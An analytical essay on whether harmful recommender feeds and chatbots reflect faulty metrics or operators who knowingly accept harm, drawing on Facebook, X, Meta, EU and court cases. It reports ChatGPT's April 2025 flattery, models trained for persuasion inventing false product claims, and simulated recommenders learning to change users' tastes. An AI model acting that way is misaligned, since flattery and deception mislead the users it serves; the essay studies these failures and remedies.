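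It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because the three models learned from fixed collections of replies, while OpenAI had added ratings from a live service to a model already in use. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an older analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' long-term wellbeing, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. A developer that trains on approval today therefore has good reason to expect sycophancy.

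### Sales, votes and engagement

A chatbot that sells things is meant to serve someone other than the person reading its messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people then compared two messages at a time, and the training reinforced the one that most of them preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

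The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that a third model, GPT-4o, judged deceptive, meaning misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
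| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The paper's summary reports the largest increase as 188.6%, which is correct but sounds worse than the same increase given as a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The summary also pairs some gains with increases in deception from a different model or training method.

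The results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people were defined by facts such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by the Llama sales model. The people preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time, so the training made the model more persuasive to humans. But misrepresentation had risen by only about three pitches per thousand, so false claims can't account for most of the trained version's advantage. Better writing probably accounts for more of it.

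### When the sponsor profits

Whether the false claim about the watch case's silicone reveals a faulty objective depends on how it affects the seller's profit. Suppose that 1,000 honest pitches sell 50 cases at a profit of $10 each, or $500 in total. A more persuasive model sells 56, but some buyers return the case after discovering that the description was false. Each return costs the seller $15 plus the original profit. With four returns, the seller makes $460, so the training has raised sales but lowered profit. With one return, the seller makes $535, which is more than the honest pitches earned.

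In the first case, the seller has a faulty objective and a commercial reason to fix it. In the second, the seller profits from the deception. A seller who hasn't noticed it may still be dismayed to discover it, but one who sees the false descriptions and keeps them is a misaligned principal. This is true even if the seller told the chatbot to be truthful, because that instruction is only a stated goal.

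The developer of the underlying model and the seller who uses it may want different things. If the developer's written rules forbid deceiving customers, the same pitch violates the developer's goal while serving the seller's. OpenAI's training service applied such a limit when it rejected El and Zou's election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement.

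Advertising could bring the same conflict into a general-purpose chatbot. In a December 2025 memo, Altman postponed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). When a user pays a fixed subscription, an extra conversation uses computing power and brings in no direct revenue. With adverts, it can bring in money, so the company has more reason to value return visits for their own sake. Advertisers may also want the chatbot to recommend products that an impartial adviser would not.

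An outsider could test for this by asking a chatbot the same shopping questions with and without a sponsor, and checking its recommendations against independent product ratings. If the sponsor's product moved up the list when better ones were available, the chatbot would be favouring the sponsor over the user. The response test would still be needed to determine whether the operator wanted that.

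## How the cases sort, and which stay mixed

The table below applies the response test and the cost test to the main cases. Each row covers one decision or one part of a system, because a company can make an honest mistake in one and a harmful choice in another. Confidence is high if only a very surprising document could overturn the diagnosis, and low if an ordinary one could.

| Case | Harm | Did decision-makers know? | Cost of the fix to the operator | What they did | Diagnosis (confidence) |
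|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions, 2017–20 | More false and toxic posts in feeds | Staff suspected it early and confirmed it in 2019 | No measured loss of activity | Cut it in steps, to zero in 2020 | Faulty objective (fairly high) |
| Facebook's boost for long reshare chains (downstream MSI), 2020 | False and divisive posts | Yes, Zuckerberg heard the evidence | Some MSI, amount unpublished | Removed it for civic and health posts, kept it for most others | Misaligned principal (fairly high) |
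| Facebook's "bad for the world" demotion, 2020 | Posts that users thought damaging | Staff did; executives' part is unclear | Fewer sessions, amount unpublished | Approved a weaker version | Misaligned principal (moderate) |
| Meta's political content, 2021–25 | Quarrels, unreliable news, possibly threats | Yes | Unpublished | Reduced it, then brought it back | Undecided |
| X's weight on replies, 2023–26 | An angrier feed than users wanted | Yes, but since when is unknown | Unpublished | Favoured friends' posts from July 2026 | Faulty objective (low) |
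| Musk's boost to his own tweets, 2023 | Mostly annoyance | Yes | Probably some engagement | Weakened it but kept it | System served its owner (high); misaligned principal (low, as the harm was small) |
| X's conservative lean, 2023–24 | Shifts in users' opinions | Unknown | Possibly some engagement | Unknown | Undecided |
| Grok's searches for Musk's views, 2025 | Answers that may copy the owner's | Yes, once users noticed | A short change to a prompt | Fixed it within days | Faulty objective (low) |
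| Simulated recommenders | Changed tastes | No real operator | From almost nothing to 30% of engagement | Not applicable | None possible |
| Sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform, 2022 | Later nights | Yes, after the experiment | Probably some use | Unknown | Undecided |
| Instagram's like counts, 2019–21 | Teenagers' worry about likes | Yes, though the benefit of hiding them was uncertain | About 1% of Instagram's revenue | Made hiding them optional | Misaligned principal (low to moderate) |
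| Private accounts for teenagers, 2019–24 | Contact from strangers | Yes, according to plaintiffs | An estimated 1.5 million teenage users a year | Delayed, then adopted them in stages | Misaligned principal during the delay (moderate) |
| Scam adverts on Meta, 2024–25 | Money lost to fraud | Yes | Part of about $7 billion a year | Reduced them gradually | Misaligned principal (fairly high) |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Bad advice, encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Testers noticed something wrong; how clearly is disputed | Some return visits | Withdrew the update within days | Faulty objective (fairly high) |

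Operators mostly adopted the fixes that sacrificed little use or revenue, and weakened, delayed or refused those that sacrificed a lot. Some of that pattern comes from the cost test, which can identify a misaligned principal only where a fix meant a large loss. It is more revealing that no operator in the table freely gave up a large, measured amount of use or revenue to remove a harm. Meta came closest with private accounts for teenagers, a change it began before the scandal of autumn 2021, but two years after its researchers recommended it.

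The table is a biased sample. Much of it comes from leaked files and from lawyers suing Meta, and both leakers and lawyers had little reason to publicise an expensive fix that executives had approved.

### One formula, two faults

Facebook's formula appears in the table twice, with opposite diagnoses. The formula added up points from separate terms, so an investigator can diagnose each term by asking how deleting it would affect *W* and *G*. Deleting the points for angry reactions improved the feed with no loss that Facebook could measure. Deleting downstream MSI would probably have improved the feed too, but with a loss to Facebook that Zuckerberg was unwilling to accept if it was material.

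Someone looking at the feed could not have told the two faults apart. In a hypothetical example, an angry post beats a calm one by 50 points, and 20 of the angry post's points come from angry reactions and 80 from downstream MSI. If engineers remove the points for angry reactions, the angry post still wins by 30. The company can truthfully say it has corrected a mistake, but users still see the same post at the top. If engineers remove the points for downstream MSI instead, the calm post wins by 30.

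### When an error becomes a choice

A case of a faulty objective becomes a case of a misaligned principal once someone with the authority to fix the harm knowingly accepts it. For Facebook's reshares, the records show roughly when this happened.

Hagey and Horwitz report that the company's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and that many said their feeds had got worse. A later staff memo described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". That language fits an error, and the staff were writing for colleagues, not the press. But staff could know that the feed had deteriorated without knowing which part of the formula to change, and they proposed slowing reshares only in April 2019. By the time Zuckerberg heard the wider proposal a year later, Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it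 evidently thought the fix worked well enough to use in places with serious ethnic violence. The formula was therefore a faulty objective in 2018 and, in this one respect, probably a choice from April 2020. The diagnosis for the months in between depends on what senior executives had read.

The weight on angry reactions also stayed in place for more than a year after staff had confirmed the harm. That row is still labelled "faulty objective" because, according to the known records, the delay came from caution about treating one emotion differently from others. A memo showing that an executive had kept the weight to protect the number of comments would change the diagnosis.

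A choice can also become an error. Suppose an operator knowingly keeps a feed full of angry posts because it increases visits, and after three years the anger starts driving away users and advertisers. The metric may still be rising, but the feed no longer gives the operator what it wants. Something like this may have happened at Facebook, where one data scientist called the effects of the 2018 formula "an increasing liability". In 2021, the company began testing a feed that relied less on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

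### Misaligned AI, or a business getting what it wants

*Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether feeds like X's are misaligned or "only aligned to their own motives". Writers on AI disagree on the answer.

Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) treated recommenders as an early case of misaligned AI. The systems raise easily measured numbers, such as clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon said were only weakly related to what users care about. Russell's argument that feeds learn to change their users belongs to the same tradition. Vendrov and Nixon thought an aligned recommender ought to be valuable, but said companies had not already solved the problem because the research was too hard and risky for any one company and some of its benefits would go to others. They expected companies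 to invest heavily in aligned recommenders once someone showed that they were practical and profitable. They gave about a 30% chance that their model of the problem was badly wrong.

The table suggests that they overrated the technical obstacle. Facebook had already built and tested the strong "bad for the world" demotion, and Instagram had done the same with hidden like counts, but these fixes hurt the business too much. Research can still help by finding fixes that do less damage to the business. Facebook's second version of the demotion removed some of the harm without losing sessions, and even an executive who cares only about sessions would accept a fix like that.

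Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments, that the post had hardly any evidence of harm. One of its sources was on users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, and another was on phones. Vendrov and Nixon later agreed that this evidence was weak but said their main argument did not rely on it. Shah also doubted that altruistic outsiders could improve on a company's own engineers unless the company's incentives departed from what was good. That departure is the gap between *W* and *G*, so the case for outside help is strongest where the operator is part of the problem.

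The science fiction writer Ted Chiang blamed businesses in a 2023 New Yorker essay. In a passage that Slashdot's *Will AI Become the New McKinsey?* quotes, he compares AI to the consultancy McKinsey, which advised Purdue Pharma on selling more of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. On this view, social media companies successfully use machine learning to keep people scrolling. According to ProMarket (2025), they do so because users' actions reliably indicate attention, which companies can sell to advertisers. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) trace how a user's wish for connection becomes engagement metrics in the recommender, daily active users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. They describe such systems as aligned with their operator's intention but not with society's interests.

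This explains Meta's scam adverts well, but not the angry reactions, which Facebook stopped counting with no measurable loss. It also doesn't explain Musk's boost, which probably reduced engagement.

In Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, Korinek describes both kinds of failure in the leaked Facebook files. Korinek attributes most of the problems to a lack of *social control*, because Zuckerberg seems to have put engagement ahead of the common good, but treats one as a failure of *direct control*. Zuckerberg launched a campaign to promote Covid vaccines in March 2021, and Facebook instead became a source of rampant misinformation about them.

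The division is sensible, but both halves need qualifying. Korinek lists the 2018 formula among the cases where Facebook put engagement first, although one of its harmful terms was a mistake. The vaccine example may also be less clear than it looks. MPR News' *People or profit?* (2021) reports that Facebook's researchers found that subtle changes to how people viewed posts could easily have reduced anti-vaccine misinformation. If so, the chief executive may have had more control than he used, depending on whether he knew of the changes and what Facebook would have given up to make them.

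An engineer on Netflix's recommender had a more basic complaint, replying to Vendrov and Nixon, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer argued that people would surely rather have Netflix's suggestions than random ones, so the recommender was already aligned in that sense, and that without a measurement nobody could say whether it was improving. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, suggested asking, as a minimal standard, whether users are better off because the recommender exists.

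The engineer is right about any accusation that names neither a principal nor an alternative. But the alternative to a harmful feed is usually a particular change the operator could have made, not a random feed, and an experiment can measure how that change affects users and the operator. According to another comment in the exchange, Netflix makes its money from subscriptions, not viewing, so its interests match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want. This defence of Netflix is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a feed that advertisers pay for, and it leaves out effects on people who don't subscribe.

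Some of the disagreement is only about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals for an aligned system: that it reliably does what its developers intend, that it does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own that could lead to a takeover. The first two are close to direct and social alignment. Korinek and Balwit complain that several well-known definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are.

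People still disagree about what recommenders can teach us about more powerful AI. Facebook's angry reactions and ChatGPT's flattery are good examples of a metric producing results that the people who chose it didn't want. But the table has no example of a deployed system resisting its operator. When Facebook changed its weights and OpenAI withdrew its update, both systems behaved differently. The simulated recommenders that learned to change their users are closer to what worries researchers such as Russell, but nobody has shown that a real recommender has learned to do this.

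### Who gains from each label

Companies have legal reasons to call a harm an error. In 2021, Haugen's lawyers took her complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. The New York Times' *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?* (2021) explained that a case against top executives would have to show that they explicitly knew about concealment or lies. Chiang, quoted by jmason (2023) in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, points out that a company can also blame software by saying it is only doing what "the algorithm" says, even though it commissioned the algorithm.

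Opponents in court have the opposite interest. When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that the company had "intentionally deceived the public", as Ortutay reports. Jones was also announcing $353 million for Virginia, and a settlement sounds more impressive as a response to deliberate deception than to a badly chosen metric.

These interests don't always line up so neatly. A company that blames its software too often will worry advertisers, who want to know that someone is in charge. A reformer who wants to work with a company's engineers may prefer to talk about errors, since people are more willing to fix a bug than to admit to a motive. Researchers who want attention for AI safety gain from calling feeds misaligned AI, because feeds are an example that billions of people have used.

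Facebook has also used a third label, the difficult trade-off. It told reporters that it did not "systematically and willfully ignore" inconvenient research, and that critics had picked quotations to make complex issues look as if they had only one right answer. Facebook thus admits that it made choices but denies that they were wrong. This defence suits some decisions better than others, because deciding whether to discount anger at corrupt governments is much harder than deciding whether to keep taking money from probable fraudsters.

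Headlines can be just as selective. In its headline on the emoji story, The Washington Post said that Facebook's formula "fostered rage and misinformation". Techdirt offered a replacement that ended with "leading to unintended consequences". Both descriptions are defensible for 2017, but "unintended" was harder to defend by late 2019, when staff had confirmed the problem and the weight was still in place.

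If an error becomes a choice once a company knows about it, the company can protect itself by not finding out. Haugen's disclosures included 19 internal Meta studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023). A company without such research would have been easier to defend. According to a video linked from CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026), a witness at the 2026 trial testified that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach.

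### The undecided cases

Most of the unsettled cases are missing a particular piece of evidence. For X's weight on replies, we don't know when managers learned of the problem, and for the sleep reminders, we don't know what the platform did after its experiment. To classify X's conservative lean, we would need evidence of an order from Musk or of a period when the lean was reducing engagement. For OpenAI's conduct since April 2025, we would need a record of how the company handled a version that raised daily use but failed a test for flattery.

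Meta's reversal on political content is harder to classify. Its internal emails could settle why Meta changed course, but people who agree about everything Meta did may still disagree about how much political argument a feed should contain.

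## Which remedies suit which diagnosis

Repairing an operator's metric gives the operator more of what it wants, which helps the public only if the operator wants something harmless. In a hypothetical example, a feed is worth $60 million a year to its operator and does $20 million a year of harm to other people. Another feed would be worth $80 million a year to the operator, but the system misses it because the metric is inaccurate. When engineers make the metric more accurate, the system switches to the second feed.

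| | Worth to the operator | Harm to others | Worth minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Operator's best feed, if it does a lot of harm | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Operator's best feed, if it does little harm | 80 | 10 | 70 |

If the second feed does 45 units of harm, the repair adds 25 and more than doubles the total, because the fault in the old metric happened to protect the public. If the second feed does only 10, the repair removes 10 and helps everyone. Someone who cares only about the harm and doesn't know which case is real should therefore oppose the repair if the first case is more than about 29% likely.

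A misaligned principal needs a reason to want a different feed. Suppose engineers could also build a calm feed that is worth 55 to the operator and does 5 of harm. The operator has no reason to choose it. But if a law makes the operator pay a share *t* of the harm, the calm feed beats the harmful one when

55 − 5*t* > 80 − 45*t*,

which is true once *t* exceeds 62.5%. A more accurate metric then helps the public too, because it helps the operator find the calm feed. With a misaligned principal, the charge should therefore come before the repair.

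### Better metrics for operators who want them

A platform can improve its metric by surveying a small sample of users about whether particular posts were worth their time, training a model to predict the answer for every other post, and adding the prediction to the weighted sum. In the earlier example, the angry post scored 0.45 and the calm one 0.18. If users have a 20% chance of calling the angry post worthwhile and a 60% chance of saying so about the calm one, giving the prediction a weight of 1 raises the totals to 0.65 and 0.78. The calm post then ranks higher.

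Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments tested this method, and the weaker version removed some objectionable posts without reducing visits. Facebook's survey asked about effects on the world. This wording matters because a survey of what users want to see, like the one by Milli and colleagues, will miss most of the harm to anyone else.

Long experiments correct a different error, that of mistaking a quick gain for a lasting one. Google ran them on search adverts, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). For a long period, one group of users saw different adverts from another. Google then showed both groups the same adverts, so any remaining difference in clicks reflected what users had learned. Users who had seen too many adverts, or poor ones, had learned to ignore them. Google halved the number of adverts in mobile search, and the researchers estimated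 that this would increase revenue in the long run. For feeds, though, even a year-long test can favour a version that raises engagement by changing people's tastes, so the method works best alongside surveys.

A third method ranks posts by the values users say they hold. The researchers who found that X's feed departs from those values have built a Chrome extension that does this, according to Stanford University. Epstein says it is not a cure-all, since it could produce feeds that only echo a user's tastes. People may also describe the values they would like to have rather than the ones they hold. An extension doesn't need the operator's cooperation, though, so it can help even where the principal is misaligned. Piccardi and colleagues used one in their experiment on X. But few people install such tools, and a desktop extension doesn't change the feed in a phone app.

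*Bridging* methods favour posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. In an invented example, 90% of left-wing readers and 30% of right-wing readers approve of one post, while 55% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval, 60% to 55%, but a ranking based on each post's lower figure favours the second, 55% to 30%.

X already uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts. The software models each rating of a note as

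rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where *μ* is a general average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is high enough, so praise from people who share the note's politics counts for little. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that after a note appeared, a post's reposts fell by 46% and its likes by 44%. That is encouraging evidence about labels, but ranking a whole feed this way is a larger change. It could bury a justified complaint about a corrupt official whose supporters dislike it.

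An operator with a faulty objective has a good reason to adopt these methods even if no law requires it, because its current metric doesn't serve its goals. The obstacles are mostly internal, such as a team's target for this quarter's visits, which executives can change once a long experiment gives them a reason to. An operator that really wants this quarter's visits will keep its feed even after seeing the same results.

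### Making the harm expensive

Liability gives such an operator a reason to change. One obstacle in the United States is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In its child safety case against Meta, New Mexico sued over the company's own conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" rather than suing it as a publisher, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice.

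In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had violated consumer law 75,000 times, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million for a five-year fund to reduce the harm, but he refused to order Meta to redesign its recommendation algorithms, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports. The New Mexico Department of Justice calls the ruling the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence.

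Courts have reason to be wary of redesigning feeds, because a judge can't easily know which weights would reduce a harm, and engineers change the weights every few months. A charge leaves the choice to the company, which knows most about its own system and will look for the cheapest fix. But the charge has to depend on the harm. A fixed sum, once paid, gives Meta no further reason to improve the feed unless it expects to be sued again if the harm continues. The August settlement with the other states relies instead on specific limits and an auditor.

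Liability also works better for some harms than others. Victims of a fraudulent advert can show which advert they clicked on and how much money they lost. But nobody can work out how much of a person's hostility towards the opposing political party came from a feed, and a company facing large payments for polarization might hide all political argument to be safe.

### Europe's duty to look for harm

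The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify and evaluate the systemic risks their services pose, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design* explains. They must also reduce those risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Regulators can enforce these duties without waiting for victims to sue or proving that anyone wanted the harm.

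During 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms, turned to recommenders:

- **February.** It issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026).
- **July.** It made a similar finding against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), which covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems".
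- **November.** It objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported the finding on November 6.
- **December.** It found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, as it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

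All four findings are preliminary, so the companies can still reply and the Commission can change its conclusions. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. By Meta's own earlier estimate, higher-risk scam adverts earned it that much worldwide in about 21 months. The maximum is far more than the $1 billion in fines that Meta's staff had expected in 2024, though the Commission may impose much less.

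The December finding also shows how a duty to assess risks can help with diagnosis. According to the European Commission, Meta identified the risk of scam adverts, but the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. Those reports are dated evidence of what the company knew, and investigators can compare them with what it did next. Without them, outsiders would have to wait for a leak before they could apply the response test.

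But the company writes its own assessment and may leave things out. The Commission says Meta did not consider features such as personalised recommendations and infinite scroll when it assessed addictive design. Outside researchers can check for such omissions only if platforms let them. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Even good access would mostly show what users see rather than what the operator wants.

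Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the July decision has a contestable legal basis and makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. It also quotes the Commission's view that Meta should make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". That aim is reasonable, but the instruction is so vague that Meta could shift weight from comments to another proxy that rewards the same posts. Meta would have good reason to do this if it still wanted the visits.

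### Punishing false promises

A government can also punish a company for what it says about its feed, without changing the feed itself. New Mexico brought such a case against Facebook in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On September 25, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.

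The statements concerned users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the investigation that Facebook promised after the scandal. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors found wilful violations in all five categories. But the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid, according to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026).

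Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion in October. In *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026), Hendricks explains that Mathew found Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

To decide such a case, a court has to compare the company's stated goal with what the company knew it was doing, but it doesn't have to decide what a good feed would look like. Internal warnings are the natural evidence, as they are for the response test. The law is therefore well suited to dealing with hypocrisy, but not with a company that openly pursues a harmful goal. A company can also comply by promising less, so the verdict may lead companies to keep their official goals vague.

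The size of the penalty is the weakest part of the judgment. Jurors multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state and reached about 43.9 million violations, an average of 1.7 million per statement. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have been $219 billion, but Mathew reduced it. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the calculation seemed to involve a lot of duplicate counting. If the court had counted each of the state's 2.1 million residents only once, the maximum would have been about $10.5 billion.

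Meta expects to win on appeal. It argues that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that a fine this large is unconstitutional. It had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion. The judge has not yet decided whether to appoint an independent monitor, which may affect Facebook's future conduct more than the fine.

### Free speech

Meta also calls the case a tax on speech, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Meta's spokesman told Schuettler that the company has a First Amendment right to manage its platforms as it believes best serves its community.

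American law gives this argument some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. An operator therefore has a stronger legal argument if it defends a harmful feed as its own editorial choice than if it blames an algorithm that merely follows clicks. But the editorial defense comes close to admitting that the operator has the feed it wants, while blaming the algorithm may make it look more innocent.

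People who don't care about Meta's rights can still worry about the government's power, because officials who can punish a "harmful" ranking can press a company to bury their critics. Laws that require a company to test for harm, share data with researchers and tell the truth give officials less room to do this than laws about which posts should rank first. But those requirements also do less to change the feed if the operator is content to publish its results and carry on as before.

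### Systems that can refuse

A weighted sum applies whatever weights its engineers enter, so Twitter's software had no mechanism for rejecting the change when staff multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. But developers can train a language model to decline some instructions, and the largest developers publish rules about which ones. The rules have to deal with three parties: the developer, the business customers that build products on the model, and the people who use those products. Anthropic calls the business customers "operators" and OpenAI calls them "developers".

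Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets business customers restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users. A customer can limit Claude to certain topics, give it another name and tell it to keep information confidential. Whatever the customer wants, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should also not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests, for instance with false urgency.

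OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's basic rules come first, and business customers can't override them. Business customers' instructions come next, followed by users'. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The Spec's 2025 versions treat honesty as a default that explicit instructions can partly change, whereas Anthropic's constitution treats it as very nearly absolute.

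Both documents would probably stop a shop's chatbot from inventing a silicone watch case, but they don't stop the shop from telling it to discuss only the shop's own products, even when a competitor sells something better. That may be acceptable in a shop, where customers expect it, but it would be much worse in a general adviser that people believe is impartial.

Limits on the developer are harder to enforce. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it advises users, and should refuse the company's requests if they are seriously unethical. But Anthropic trains Claude and can retrain it, and Claude is not supposed to resist, with good reason. Resistance would be dangerous if a model's objective were faulty, and OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days partly because the model did nothing to prevent it. But the same arrangement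 leaves users with little protection if the developer is the misaligned principal.

Someone outside the company would then have to enforce the rules. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm, and it applies to both developers and their customers. Consumer law might also help, because a published rule is a public statement. If a developer promised that its model would never manipulate users and then trained it to do so, a state could bring a case much like New Mexico's. The state would need evidence that the developer knew, because a model can break its developer's rules without the developer intending it, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

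### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

If outsiders mistake a misaligned principal for a faulty objective, they will offer the operator better metrics. The operator may use them to find the feed that is worth 80 and does 45 of harm. More often, perhaps, it will run a trial and adopt only what costs it nothing, as Instagram more or less did when it made hidden like counts optional. The public then loses years waiting for the trial to bring about a real change.

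The opposite mistake is to punish an operator that would have fixed the problem willingly. A fine doesn't help engineers find which part of a formula is at fault, and it may make them less willing to look. After its chatbot flattered users too much in 2025, OpenAI published an account of what its tests had missed. If the company had expected that account to become the main evidence in a lawsuit, its lawyers would probably have advised a much shorter one.

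When liability depends on what a company knew, it can be cheaper for the company not to find out. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its feed does serious harm. A study to find out would cost $1 million, and fixing the harm would cost $10 million. If the company never runs the study, a court will have trouble proving what it knew, and the expected penalty if the feed is harmful is only $5 million.

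| Rule | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty depends on knowledge | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 |
| Same, with a fine of 4 for failing to look | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 |
| Penalty of 15 for the harm, known or not | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 5 |

Under the first rule, a company that cares only about money doesn't run the study. Either of the other two changes its decision. The DSA resembles the second, because it makes failing to assess a risk an offence in itself. The third can be enforced without reading the company's emails, but it also penalizes a company that looked carefully and honestly missed the harm.

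The danger is real, although it is hard to tell how much of their research companies have already abandoned. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't publish its research on users, because he had seen during a famous leak how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". His worry had some basis, since press reports of Meta's findings on teenage girls did leave out important context. But secrecy also hides findings that people would interpret correctly.

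A legislature could reduce the penalty for a harm that a company discovers through its own research, reports to a regulator and fixes by a deadline. An operator with a faulty objective would lose little by accepting those terms. A misaligned principal could report the harm and then let the deadline pass, but its own report would be evidence against it.
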